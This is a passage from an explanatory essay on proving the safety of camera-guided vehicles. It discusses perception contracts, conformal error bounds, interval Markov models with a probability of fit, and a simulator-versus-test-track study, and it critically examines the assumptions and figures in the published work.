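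These errors don't invalidate the method, and correcting the rotation means changing a few terms and running the proof again. Anyone can find them by hand because the whole camera model fits on two pages. The reconstructed airport has 878,217 blobs with 13 numbers each, about 11 million numbers in all, and nobody can find a mistake in it by reading. An explicit model is easier to audit, but it covers much less. A model made from images may include shadows and clutter that no engineer would have thought to list, but the only way to find out which it includes is to generate images and compare them with the real place.

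## Steering proofs that assume only a bound on perception error

A car's control program receives only the perception network's estimates, not the camera's images. A proof about steering can therefore do without any model of images, hand-built or learned, if it assumes a bound on the error in those estimates. This is probably the best reply to the objection that nobody can describe everything in front of a camera.

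### One condition to prove and one to measure

The perception contract C(s) is the set of estimates that a proof allows when the true state is s, for example every position within 30 cm of the true one. Let N be the perception network, K the control program, f the vehicle's motion over one time step, and I a set of states that contains no crash. The safety argument depends on two conditions.

Provable condition: for every s in I and every ŝ in C(s), f(s, K(ŝ)) is in I.

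Empirical condition: for every s in I and every ξ that occurs in use, N(h(s, ξ)) is in C(s).

Suppose the car starts in I and both conditions hold. The camera and network produce an estimate in C(s), and the resulting command takes the car to another state in I. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the car never leaves I.

The sensor function h appears only in the empirical condition, so a verifier can check the provable condition without information about light, weather or pixels. The braking car at the start had a contract of this kind, and its braking rule tolerated overestimates of up to about 5.1 m.

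Computer scientists call this way of dividing a proof assume-guarantee reasoning. As *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* explains, an engineer writes down what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Perception and control fit together if the perception component's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption.

### A contract for a lane-keeping car

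Sayan Mitra's group at Illinois, which also developed abstract rendering, applied the idea to a small electric vehicle in the Gazebo simulator. In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, studied a car that finds its lane with LaneNet, a widely used network. LaneNet takes colour images of 512 × 256 pixels, or 393,216 numbers, and the rest of the perception software reduces its output to two: the distance d from the lane centre and the angle ψ between the car and the lane. The controller steers by the angle

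ψ + arctan(k·d / v)

up to a maximum, where v is the speed and k determines how sharply the car returns to the centre.

Hsieh and colleagues write that "it does not make sense to prove anything mathematically about" the sensor function, and they assume only that they can sample from it. They divided the states within 1.2 m of the lane centre and 15° of its direction into up to 160 cells and built C(s) separately for each.

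1. They ran the perception software on simulated images from the cell and fitted a straight-line formula that predicts the average estimate from the true d and ψ. This average is the centre of C(s). It is often some way from the truth, because the network has different biases in different parts of the lane.
2. An optimisation program searched for the estimate closest to this centre that would make the car violate the safety requirement from some state in the cell. The radius of C(s) is just below that distance.
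3. They counted how many estimates from simulated images fell inside C(s), and called this share the precision. (The word has a different meaning here from its use for image generators.)

What the controller can tolerate thus determines the contract's size, and the network's errors determine only its centre. The contract satisfies the provable condition by construction. Hsieh and colleagues also inserted the contract into the controller's C code and verified the result with the code checker CBMC.

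The calculation took between 7 and 10 seconds per cell, and less than 23 minutes for the finest grid. LaneNet's size did not slow it down, since the optimisation program does not analyse the network.

The requirement was that the combined error √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians, not grow from one step to the next. It starts at no more than about 1.23, so if it never grows, the car stays less than 2 m from the centre and does not leave the lane.

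More than 90% of the estimates fell inside the contract in some cells, but almost none did around the lane centre. Precision improved with smaller cells. It also improved when the test images showed only two-lane roads instead of a mix of two-, four- and six-lane roads, because the estimates then varied less. Restricting the roads makes the empirical condition easier to meet, but the result then applies to fewer roads.

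Hsieh and colleagues are not justified in concluding that the system is safe in the parts of the lane with a precision above 90%. They reason that the contract probably covers all the real estimates there. But the empirical condition requires every estimate to be in C(s), and at a precision of 90%, if the camera takes ten images a second, about one estimate per second is outside it. Such an estimate need not cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies to the drive.

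They are more careful about sampling error. With N independent images, the true precision is, with 90% confidence, at least

observed precision − √(ln 10 / 2N)

With the minimum of 300 images per cell, the formula subtracts 6.2 percentage points, which is needlessly pessimistic when all 300 estimates are inside. In that case the formula gives a lower limit of 93.8%, while the calculation used for the braking car's test drives gives 99.2%. Either limit applies to one cell at a time, so with 160 cells a few of the limits could well be wrong.

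The images came equally from all simulated states and environments, in daylight and at dawn. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the precision as the probability that the system is safe, because nobody knows how this mix of images relates to actual driving conditions.

### Why the contract was narrowest in the safest place

It seems odd that a car in the middle of its lane should have the least room for error. A simplified car shows the reason. Let y be its distance from the centre, and suppose that at each step it corrects half of the distance it estimates. If the estimate is wrong by e, then

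next y = y − (y + e)/2 = (y − e)/2

The table gives the largest error, in either direction, that two different requirements allow.

| True distance from centre | Distance must not grow | Car must stay within 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | 2.4 m |
| 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 2.1 m |
| 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 1.8 m |
| 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |

A perfectly centred car needs a perfect estimate if its distance from the centre must not grow, because any error would increase that distance. If the car only has to stay within 1.2 m of the centre, it has the most room for error when it is centred. The camera and controller are the same in both columns.

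Hsieh and colleagues consider the failure at the centre unimportant because a centred car is in no danger. That is reasonable as a judgment about danger, but a car that keeps its lane well spends most of its time near the centre, so the proof fails where the car usually is. For these states, Hsieh and colleagues suggest other verification techniques or a mixture of coarse and fine cells. Judging by the second column, a different safety requirement would also help.

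The simplified car also shows that a more conservative assumption about perception error, meaning a larger limit, is harder to prove safe. Suppose an engineer wants one limit that applies everywhere in the 1.2 m band. A limit of 0.5 m is easy to prove safe, but the camera's error may exceed it. A limit of 1 m is more likely to hold and can still be proved safe. With a limit of 1.3 m the proof fails, because a car 1.2 m to the right whose estimate is 1.3 m too far to the left moves to 1.25 m, outside the band. If the engineer widens the band to 2 m, the point at which the car leaves its lane, the error limit can also rise to 2 m. No verifier could prove a larger limit safe, because errors above 2 m really could steer this car out of its lane.

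In general, let C_max(s) be all the estimates from which the controller keeps the car in I, and let C_real(s) be all the estimates that the camera and network actually produce. The provable condition requires C(s) to lie inside C_max(s), and the empirical condition requires C(s) to contain C_real(s). A contract that meets both exists only if

C_real(s) ⊆ C_max(s) for every s in I

Enlarging C(s) makes the empirical claim safer, but only up to C_max(s). A verifier can calculate this limit, but an engineer needs measurements to know how close the real estimates come to it.

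A contract that bounds perception error with a circle may exclude errors that the car can tolerate. When the simplified car is 0.6 m to the right and its distance must not grow, it tolerates errors from 0.6 m to the left to 1.8 m to the right, but a symmetric limit can allow only 0.6 m in either direction. For this reason, some of the estimates that Hsieh and colleagues counted as outside the contract were probably harmless.

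### Contracts as logical formulas

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) replaces the circles with logical formulas, which can describe more complicated shapes. The method starts with a controller already proved safe with perfect perception and a finite set of images with known true states. A learning program proposes a formula that includes every pair of true state and estimate from those images. A verifier then looks for a pair that satisfies the formula but would take the system out of I. If it finds one, the learning program must propose a new formula that excludes it.

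The resulting contract covers all the sample images and meets the provable condition. Astorga and colleagues say that nobody can prove the other condition, and they recommend extensive testing with images from the field and generated images of rare events. In their tests on the lane-keeping car and a farm robot, the contracts captured safe estimates from new runs with high precision.

The farm robot drives between two rows of plants. According to *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the 2022 work, the robot hits the corn if it strays more than 22.8 cm from the middle. Beyond 30° off course, its network becomes so inaccurate that the robot may not recover. The simulated fields contained corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. As with the car, hardly any estimates made near the ideal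 path fell inside the contract.

The 2021 paper also contains a small specification error. Its formula for the unsafe states joins the two dangers with "and" instead of "or", so a robot that hits the corn while pointing straight ahead counts as safe. The error did not affect the contracts, which came from a requirement on the tracking error. A reader can find the mistake because the formula is one line long.

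Contracts can also help engineers learn more from a test drive. An engineer who only watches whether the car stays in its lane learns about the speeds and road surfaces of that drive. Astorga and colleagues point out that an engineer can learn more by checking the network's estimates against the contract, because an estimate that satisfies it is also safe at other speeds and on wet roads, if the proof covered them. This holds only for water's effect on the tyres. A wet road also looks different, which may change the network's estimates, and a dry test drive cannot reveal that.

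Other researchers in Mitra's group have applied perception contracts to aircraft. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses landing systems whose states have 6 and 12 dimensions, compared with three for lane keeping. At ten cells per dimension, a uniform grid would have 1,000 cells for the car and a trillion for the 12-dimensional system, which makes it infeasible. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) requires more than avoiding a crash, because its contract allows an estimate only if some measure of the aircraft's deviation from its intended path keeps falling. The researchers used this contract with simulated and Google Earth images to look for the range of conditions in which an automated landing system remains stable.

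*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2024) reverses the contract. Given an estimate, its method produces a set that contains the true value with high probability. This is more convenient for a running machine, which has the estimate but not the true value.

### Widths from held-out runs

In the 2022 method, the controller determines the radius of a contract, and the perception errors are measured afterwards. One can also measure the errors first, choose a bound they rarely exceed, and then work out what the controller can guarantee under that bound. Geng and colleagues did this in a December 2025 paper on state-dependent bounds, using conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

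Suppose an engineer records 99 runs, notes the largest perception error in each, and sorts the 99 values. The 95th smallest becomes the limit. If nothing distinguishes the next run from the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 95% chance of staying within the limit. For N runs and an accepted failure probability α, the limit is the value at position

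⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up.

This assumes exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of all the results, including the new one, is the same whatever order they are in. Successive images from one run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Geng and colleagues therefore count a whole run as one result.

Perception errors are often large in some states and small in others, for example because images blur at high speed. Geng and colleagues divide the states into regions and set an error limit for each, using the largest error that each run reached there. The regions' failure probabilities must add up to the total, so with a total of 5%, each of five regions might get 1%. They choose the boundaries between regions using a separate set of runs, because choosing boundaries and limits from the same data would make the limits too optimistic.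 The reachability analysis then assumes that the limits always hold, so its result holds with the same overall probability as the limits, which is 95% in this example.

They tried this on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to drive back and forth to climb a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that measures distances with laser beams (LiDAR). For each task they generated 4,000 runs and kept 2,000 for testing. For the mountain car, they used 500 of the remaining runs to determine the regions and 1,500 to determine the limits. They compared their limits with an earlier method whose limits vary with time.

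| Task | Limits vary with | Total size of computed sets | Test runs within limits | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 |
| Mountain car | 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 |
| Mountain car | time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 |
| Racing car | time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 |

For the mountain car, using two regions instead of seven gives practically the same coverage but makes the computed sets more than twice as large. A large region's error bound is set by its worst states but applies everywhere in the region, and the extra width this adds to the sets grows with each pass through the control loop. The conservatism here comes from a crude description of the errors, and a finer one reduces it but takes more computing time. For the racing car, the analysis improved only slightly on the earlier method, guaranteeing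 a distance of about 21 cm from the walls instead of 20.

The test runs confirm that the limits work when the assumption holds, but they don't test what happens when it fails. Geng and colleagues present the mountain-car experiment as a test under distribution shift, and they did train the perception network on sharp images and then blur the images in the runs. But the runs that set the limits had the same blur as the test runs, so the two groups were still exchangeable. Conformal prediction still works with a badly trained network, although the limits are wider. Setting the limits on sharp images and testing them on blurred ones would have tested a failure of the assumption.

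Exchangeability also means that the limits hold only for the controller used in all the runs, because a different controller would take the car through different states and produce different images. An engineer who changes the controller therefore has to collect new runs, even if the camera and the network stay the same. This removes some of the advantage of dividing the system into modules.

The 95% is an average over the mountain car's starting positions, which are chosen at random from an interval 0.1 units long. The guarantee would still hold if every run from one 0.005-unit stretch, 5% of the interval, went outside the limits and all other runs stayed within them. It therefore doesn't protect a car that always starts in that stretch.

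For a real vehicle, 95% per run would be far too low. A failure probability of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 runs, because with fewer, the formula needs a value larger than any recorded. Splitting that probability equally among nine regions raises the minimum to 8,999 runs through each region. Collecting that many runs is practical in a simulator but expensive on a road.

### What a contract leaves to check

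A contract is a weaker assumption than an image model. If a perception surrogate could produce every image the camera will take, the network's estimates from the surrogate's images would form a valid contract. But a contract can hold even where the surrogate's images are wrong, because the real estimates may still stay inside C(s). A surrogate has to model hundreds of thousands of pixel values correctly, or at least their effect on the network, while a contract for the lane-keeping car only has to bound two numbers correctly. An engineer can check the contract by comparing the network's output with readings from an accurate satellite receiver.

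A contract also survives changes that would invalidate a proof about images. If engineers retrain the network, the provable condition still holds for the old C(s), and they only need to measure the estimates again. They don't need to add a latent variable for snow or a dirty lens, because the contract limits the error whatever its cause. "You don't need perfect perception," says Carlone, a researcher quoted in Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*.

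But engineers still have to decide where and when to take the measurements. To do so, they need a list of conditions to sample, and this is the same list that nobody could complete for the image model. Omissions are less likely to matter here, since many conditions will turn out not to affect the estimates much, but engineers can learn which ones only by sampling them.

Dividing the system into modules also gathers the assumptions of all the modules. When the perception component guarantees what the controller assumes, that assumption no longer needs separate support. Whatever the components assume about the outside world remains. For the lane-keeping car, the final guarantee needs at least the following:

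- The estimates stay inside C(s) on the roads where the car drives.
- The car moves as the equations say, at constant speed and without its tyres slipping.
- The road is straight.
- The computer executes the controller's code as CBMC interprets it.

Astorga and colleagues include the point about motion in their theorem, which requires the environment model to allow everything that the real environment does. If an engineer has evidence that each of the four claims holds on at least 99% of drives, it follows only that all four hold together on at least 96%. This calculation is valid even if the claims tend to fail together, but the four figures must come from the same mixture of drives. Rain makes tyres slip and also changes the camera image, so a tyre figure from dry roads cannot be combined with a camera figure from wet ones.

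The modules also depend on one another because the width of C(s) comes from the equations of motion. If the tyres slip, the car may leave its lane even though every estimate was inside the contract. Engineers who find no violations during a rainy test drive have confirmed the claim about the camera, but the contract may still be too wide for a wet road.

Engineers can allow for slipping by adding it to the equations and accepting a narrower contract. Changes in visual conditions are harder to allow for in advance. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* notes that nobody had studied these methods under visual conditions other than those in which the data were collected, and proposes a way to measure how much of the guarantee still holds.

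## A mountain-car experiment that measures whether the model still fits

Engineers who rely on a perception contract assume that it holds wherever the machine is used. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (August 2025), Jordan Peper, Yan Miao, Sayan Mitra and Ivan Ruchkin proposed replacing this assumption with a measured probability. Under their method, engineers collect images where the machine will work, calculate the probability that the model behind the proof fits that place, and report this probability as part of the guarantee.

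### Ranges instead of single probabilities

A Markov decision process is a model with a finite number of states. Each state has one or more options, and each option leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. One can model a camera-guided machine this way by dividing its states into tiles and counting how often the perception network gives each estimate in each tile. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), by Corina Păsăreanu, Ravi Mangal and colleagues, did this for the taxiing network TaxiNet, using the shares observed on 11,108 test images as probabilities. But shares from a limited number of images are only approximate, and they may be far off in tiles with few images.

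An interval Markov decision process instead gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) describes it as a set of ordinary Markov decision processes that differ only in their transition probabilities. Any probabilities within the limits are allowed, as long as those for each option add up to 1. The tutorial *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) lists "bounded-parameter" and "uncertain" Markov decision processes as other names for this model.

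In Peper and colleagues' model, the options exist because the machine may be anywhere in its tile, so the same command can take it to several different tiles. The machine does not choose among these tiles, and the verifier has to assume the worst of them as well as the worst probabilities within the limits.

### The calculation for a single state

Suppose the network's estimate in one state is either good or bad, and engineers find 10 bad estimates in 200 labelled training images. Peper and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, the range of true rates of bad estimates reasonably compatible with such a count. At 98% confidence, the range is about 2% to 10%. This confidence level, 1−α, means that if the engineers repeated the data collection many times, at least 98% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate.

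The verifier then calculates the worst-case chance of safety, 1−β. Suppose the machine passes through three such states and a single bad estimate makes it fail. The verifier uses the highest allowed error rate, 0.10, each time, which gives (1 − 0.10)³ ≈ 0.73. For larger models, programs such as PRISM and Storm do the calculation.

The engineers then take the machine to a new place and label 200 frames from the same state. Before looking at them, they treat every rate of bad estimates p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If k of the 200 frames are bad, Bayes' theorem makes the probability of each rate proportional to pᵏ(1−p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. The probability of fit, 1−γ, is the share of this distribution that lies within the model's range:

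1 − γ = ∫₀.₀₂^0.10 pᵏ(1−p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ dp / ∫₀¹ pᵏ(1−p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ dp

The probability of fit is about 0.98 with 8 bad frames and about 0.01 with 30. The table compares this range with a more conservative one.

| Allowed rate of bad estimates | Worst-case chance of safety | Fit with 0 bad frames | Fit with 8 | Fit with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 73% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0% to 20% | 51% | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.96 |

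The wider range fits in all three cases, but the guaranteed chance of safety falls to about half. The narrow range has a low probability of fit even if the network makes no mistakes in the new place, because the network's true error rate is then probably below 2%. A low probability of fit therefore means only that the old calculation may not cover the new place, not that the machine is in danger.

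A low probability of fit can also mean that there are too few frames. If 2 of 50 frames are bad, the error rate is 4%, the same as with 8 of 200, but the probability of fit is only about 0.81. Before anyone has looked at any frames, the probability is 0.08, the width of the range.

When the network can give many different estimates, each has its own range. The engineers' belief is then a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the calculation to more than two outcomes. A program draws random sets of probabilities from this distribution and counts how many sets lie within all the ranges.

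### A probability about a probability

The three steps lead to two guarantees. For the environment in which the engineers collected the training data, the guarantee is:

With confidence 1−α, the chance that a run is safe is at least 1−β.

For a new environment, it is:

With probability 1−γ, the chance that a run is safe is at least 1−β.

In the example with 8 bad frames, there is a 0.98 probability that the chance of safety is at least 73%. Even if the machine always failed when the model didn't fit, an engineer could expect the next run to be safe with a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.73, or just over 0.71.

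In the new environment, α only determines how wide the ranges are. Unlike the confidence 1−α, the probability 1−γ is a degree of belief that depends on the prior. Peper and colleagues considered an ordinary significance test, but they wanted a graded answer, and such a test would only show whether the two environments differ detectably.

### Reaching a waypoint

In the experiment with changed environments, a simulated agent on a 12 × 12 map has to come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps without hitting the walls. The agent has no camera. It knows its own position exactly but receives a noisy estimate of the waypoint's position. Peper and colleagues divided the map into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each.

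With α = 0.05, the worst-case chance of success, 1−β, was 0.69 from the corner (0, 0) and rose to 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5), the closest of the ten listed starting points. The agent then ran 1,000 times in each of several environments. Each changed environment was created by shifting the waypoint estimates by a constant amount.

| Shift of the estimates | Successful runs | Median probability of fit, 1−γ |
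|---|---|---|
| none (four sets of runs) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0.00 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0.00 |
| 2.80 | 9.2% | 0.00 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0.00 |

The probability of fit was also zero for the six other shifts they report, all between 2.45 and 3.00. The method separated the unchanged environment from all the changed ones, but these were easy cases. The goal circle has a radius of 2, so an agent that went straight to a waypoint estimated 2.45 units away would stop outside it. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't conclusively label those environments as inside or outside the model. A shift that made the agent fail in 5% of runs would probably be more typical of a camera in unfamiliar weather, but the experiment doesn't show how the method would rate such a shift.

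The worst-case chances of success are harder to interpret because the published figures don't agree. In the comparison with changed environments, the lower limit for the unchanged one is 0.58. In a separate comparison of tile sizes, also with α = 0.05, the limit is 0.036 for tiles one unit wide, 0.695 for 0.75 units and 0.9998 for half a unit. But the 0.69 from the corner (0, 0) also came from half-unit tiles. Different starting points or different noise may explain the disagreement, since the paper gives the variance of the training noise as 0.5 in one place and as 0.5 to 4.0 in another. The agent succeeded in all 4,000 runs without a shift, so low limits such as 0.036 reflect the coarse tiles rather than the agent's performance.

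### The mountain car

The other experiment, again the mountain-car exercise, does use images. Positions range from −1.2 to 0.6, and the car has to reach a goal at 0.45 on the right-hand hill within 200 steps. A neural network estimates the car's position from a picture of the scene, and the controller receives this estimate and the true velocity.

Peper and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the grey images. In one example, the noise increased the position error from 0.01 to 0.25, a large error on a track 1.8 units long. They divided positions and velocities into 1,008 tiles, collected 100 images in each and sorted the estimation errors into 11 ranges. The resulting model had about 23,000 transitions and took about five minutes to build on a laptop.

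Peper and colleagues report verifying the model from two starting states, position 0.2 with velocity 0.07 and position 0.3 with velocity 0.06. In both cases, the worst-case chance of reaching the goal was 0.9991. These cars start on the right-hand slope, already moving toward the goal at or near top speed. Under the equations of motion in *Mountain Car*, Gymnasium's documentation of the exercise, a car that starts from 0.2 with full throttle in the wrong direction still passes the goal on its fourth step, moving through 0.267, 0.331 and 0.393 to 0.453. From 0.3 it takes three steps. The network's estimates therefore make no difference to whether these cars arrive, and the two results provide almost no evidence about the camera. In the standard exercise, the car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4 and has to rock back and forth to reach the goal. Peper and colleagues report no worst-case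 chance for those starting positions.

To measure the probability of fit, Peper and colleagues recorded 50 new runs with the same image noise as in training, 0.1. Geng and colleagues, in their test of conformal bounds on the same exercise, blurred the images to simulate a distribution shift for the perception network. Peper and colleagues varied α from 0.001 to 0.3 and found, as expected, that a smaller α widens the ranges, improves the fit and lowers the guaranteed chance of success. They also show example images with noise of 0.25 and 0.50, but report no probability of fit for either. They therefore never test the complete method on camera images from a changed environment.

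### From one tile to the whole machine

The probabilities of fit in the table above are medians over the tiles. Peper and colleagues also considered using the lowest value of any tile, which is more conservative, but some tiles have very few new images. The 50 mountain-car runs contain at most 10,000 estimates for 1,008 tiles, or about ten per tile on average. The uniform prior has the same weight as 11 imaginary images, one in each range of error, so it outweighs the data in an average tile. If the lowest value were used, a single tile with few new images could bring the figure for the whole system close to zero.

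The median avoids this problem but doesn't support the guarantee. Peper and colleagues say their theorem about new environments applies to their most conservative method, and the theorem assumes that the whole model fits with probability 1−γ. A median of 0.78 is possible even if the camera is useless in almost half of the tiles, including those where the machine spends most of its time.

Even the lowest value is too optimistic for the theorem, which needs the model to fit on every tile. The method treats the beliefs about different tiles as independent, so if ten tiles each fit with probability 0.95, all ten fit with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Over hundreds of tiles, the product would be close to zero unless almost every tile had a lot of data. The product would often be too pessimistic, since a machine may never enter some tiles, and a small misfit in others may not affect its safety. Peper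 and colleagues suggest focusing future validation on the states that matter most in the safety calculation.

The confidence 1−α has a similar gap, because their published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates in a tile but not among the tiles. With α = 0.05 and 1,008 tiles, about 50 tiles could have at least one wrong range even if the training data were perfectly representative. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the same kind of ranges in a program that blocks risky actions while the machine is running. It requires the error probabilities for all states and estimates to total at most α, which closes the gap but makes every range wider.

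Scarbro and Mangal also set an upper limit on the probability of estimates that never occurred in the data. For 100 images at 95% confidence, this limit is 3.6%. Peper and colleagues' algorithm sets limits only for estimates that did occur. An estimate with a true probability of 1% is absent from 100 images about 37% of the time, and it may be one that causes an accident.

### Assumptions without a probability

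The probability of fit covers only the network's error rates in each tile. Peper and colleagues take the controller and the equations of motion as known, so γ would stay the same if the tyres slipped. The verifier also depends on a list of possible next tiles, and the program that makes this list tries only the corners of each tile. It could miss a transition, because a neural controller may choose a different action somewhere in the middle. The list did include every transition in the recorded runs, and only about a fifth of the transitions on it occurred, so it was probably broad enough here. But this step is supposed to be a proof, and a sample of runs can't prove that the list is complete.

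Another assumption is that, given the tile, each estimate is independent of the others. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) states a version of this, that the probabilities of the estimates depend only on the current tile and environmental condition, such as the lighting. The assumption is reasonable in the mountain-car experiment because the simulator adds new noise to every image, but on a road, a low sun may affect every image for several minutes. Suppose that 10% of estimates are bad and that three bad ones in a row cause a crash. If the errors are independent, the probability that any given three estimates in a row are all bad is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. That probability rises to one in ten if the errors come from glare that lasts for the whole of one drive in ten. Both cases can produce the same number of bad estimates in each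 tile, so neither α nor γ would reveal the difference.

Such sequences matter in practice. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, gives the example of a car waiting to turn left. If the car repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position, it may get that vehicle's speed wrong and turn in front of it.

The new data also have to be independent samples. If the 200 frames in the example came from 200 separate drives, 8 bad ones would be good evidence of a rate near 4%. If they came from ten drives with 20 almost identical frames each, the evidence would be much weaker, but a calculation that counts frames would give 0.98 in both cases.

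Somebody also has to know the machine's true state in every frame to tell which estimates are bad. A simulator supplies the true state automatically, but on a road engineers have to measure it before the car goes into service. Finally, γ describes the environment in which they collected the frames. If the weather changes, γ stays the same until somebody labels new images.

### What the method measures, and at what cost

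Whether the model still fits remains an empirical question, but the method quantifies part of it. Engineers who want a higher probability of fit can collect more labelled images or accept a lower guaranteed chance of safety. With 200 frames for each of its 1,008 tiles, even the mountain car would need 201,600 labelled frames. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that measuring each tile separately uses a lot of data, and they hope that models covering all states at once will need less. The method cannot measure how likely the assumptions about motion, independence and the future are to hold.

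In the waypoint experiment, counting successes gives a much stronger result than the model does for the agent, starting point and environment tested. The agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs, which puts its true success rate above 99.4% with 99% confidence. Even if the medians met the theorem's conditions, the model's lower limit of 0.58 and a probability of fit between 0.65 and 0.78 would support a chance of success of only 38% to 45%.

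The model is more useful when engineers want to change the controller or starting point, because they can reuse the same images to check the new combination. A count of successful runs applies only to the combination they tested. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. A new controller changes how often the machine visits each state, but not the network's error rate in a given state. New weather does change the error rates. The ranges for each state therefore remain valid when the controller changes, provided the tiles are small enough for the error rate to be nearly the same throughout each one. A human driver could collect the images in a new place, so the car wouldn't have to steer itself there first.

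With enough of these images, engineers could replace the old ranges with new ones and run the verifier again, which would take only minutes for models of this size. The probability of fit is most useful when they have too few images to build new ranges but enough to notice that the network's errors have changed.

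## Simulated verdicts compared with a real car on a test track

In the mountain-car and waypoint experiments, even the changed environments were simulations. Comparing a model with a physical machine is harder and much more expensive. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for a self-driving car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They searched a simulator for situations in which the car would come too close to a pedestrian, then recreated some of those situations on a test track.

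### The car and the pedestrian

The car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. It had three cameras, but Apollo detected obstacles with neural networks that process data from LiDAR, a laser scanner. The experiment therefore tested the simulated LiDAR more than a simulated camera.

The track was at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The team laser-scanned and photographed the site to build a detailed three-dimensional copy for the LGSVL driving simulator, where Apollo drove a simulated car.

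In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 m at 1 m/s and pauses for 1 to 3 seconds. A run counts as unsafe if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so if the pedestrian is in front of the car, an unsafe run is at least a very close call. A pedestrian beside the car has more room at the same centre-to-centre distance.

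A program drew 1,294 combinations of these three numbers at random and simulated each one. About 2% were unsafe. The team picked two unsafe cases (F1 and F2) from the main cluster, and three marginal cases (M1 to M3) from the same area that were safe but had unsafe neighbours. They also picked two safe cases (S1 and S2) surrounded by other safe ones. They left out a second group of unsafe cases, in which the pedestrian sets off late, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

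On the track, a motor pulled a dummy on a platform across the road, and someone started the motor by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half-day for about 25 runs.

### What happened in 23 runs

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
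| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The simulated unsafe verdict held on the track in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%), and the safe verdict in 14 of 15 (93.3%). These are shares of runs, although Fremont and colleagues at one point describe them as shares of test cases. In the first run of F1, the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy paused, and then hit the dummy.

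The simulator was clearly of some use. If its verdicts were unrelated to events on the track, there would be less than a 1% chance that at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall in F1 and F2, assuming the runs were independent. But 15 runs are too few to measure how often a safe verdict is wrong. With one failure in 15, the true rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. For S1 and S2 alone, which had no failures in five runs, it could be as high as 45%. One run of S1 stayed outside the limit by only 29 cm.

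M3 had a larger simulated distance than S1, yet M3 is the one that failed. The team had classed M3 as marginal because of its unsafe neighbours, and in this very small sample the neighbours predicted the failure better than the distance did.

### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

Some of the disagreement came from how the team reproduced the cases. The dummy was started by hand, so its timing was never exact, and a positioning error can put the car in a slightly different place. Fremont and colleagues also list differences in the car's physics, the sensor data (the simulated laser scans had fewer points) and the computers that ran Apollo.

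To see how much the simulation still differed from reality after correcting the dummy's movements, the researchers took four track runs with accurate position logs, measured when the dummy had moved, and simulated each run five more times with the measured values. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths in position and timing. Two paths that are identical except for a gap of 1 m at one point, or a delay of 1 second throughout, have a distance of 1. The real and simulated paths were 5 to 11 apart, although the difference averaged along the whole path was only 0.9 to 1.4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope well.

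Even the five repeats of one simulation differed by 1 to 4. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

A small enough Skorokhod distance would let engineers transfer a guarantee from simulation to the car, much as reachset conformance does. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator is not yet accurate enough for this.

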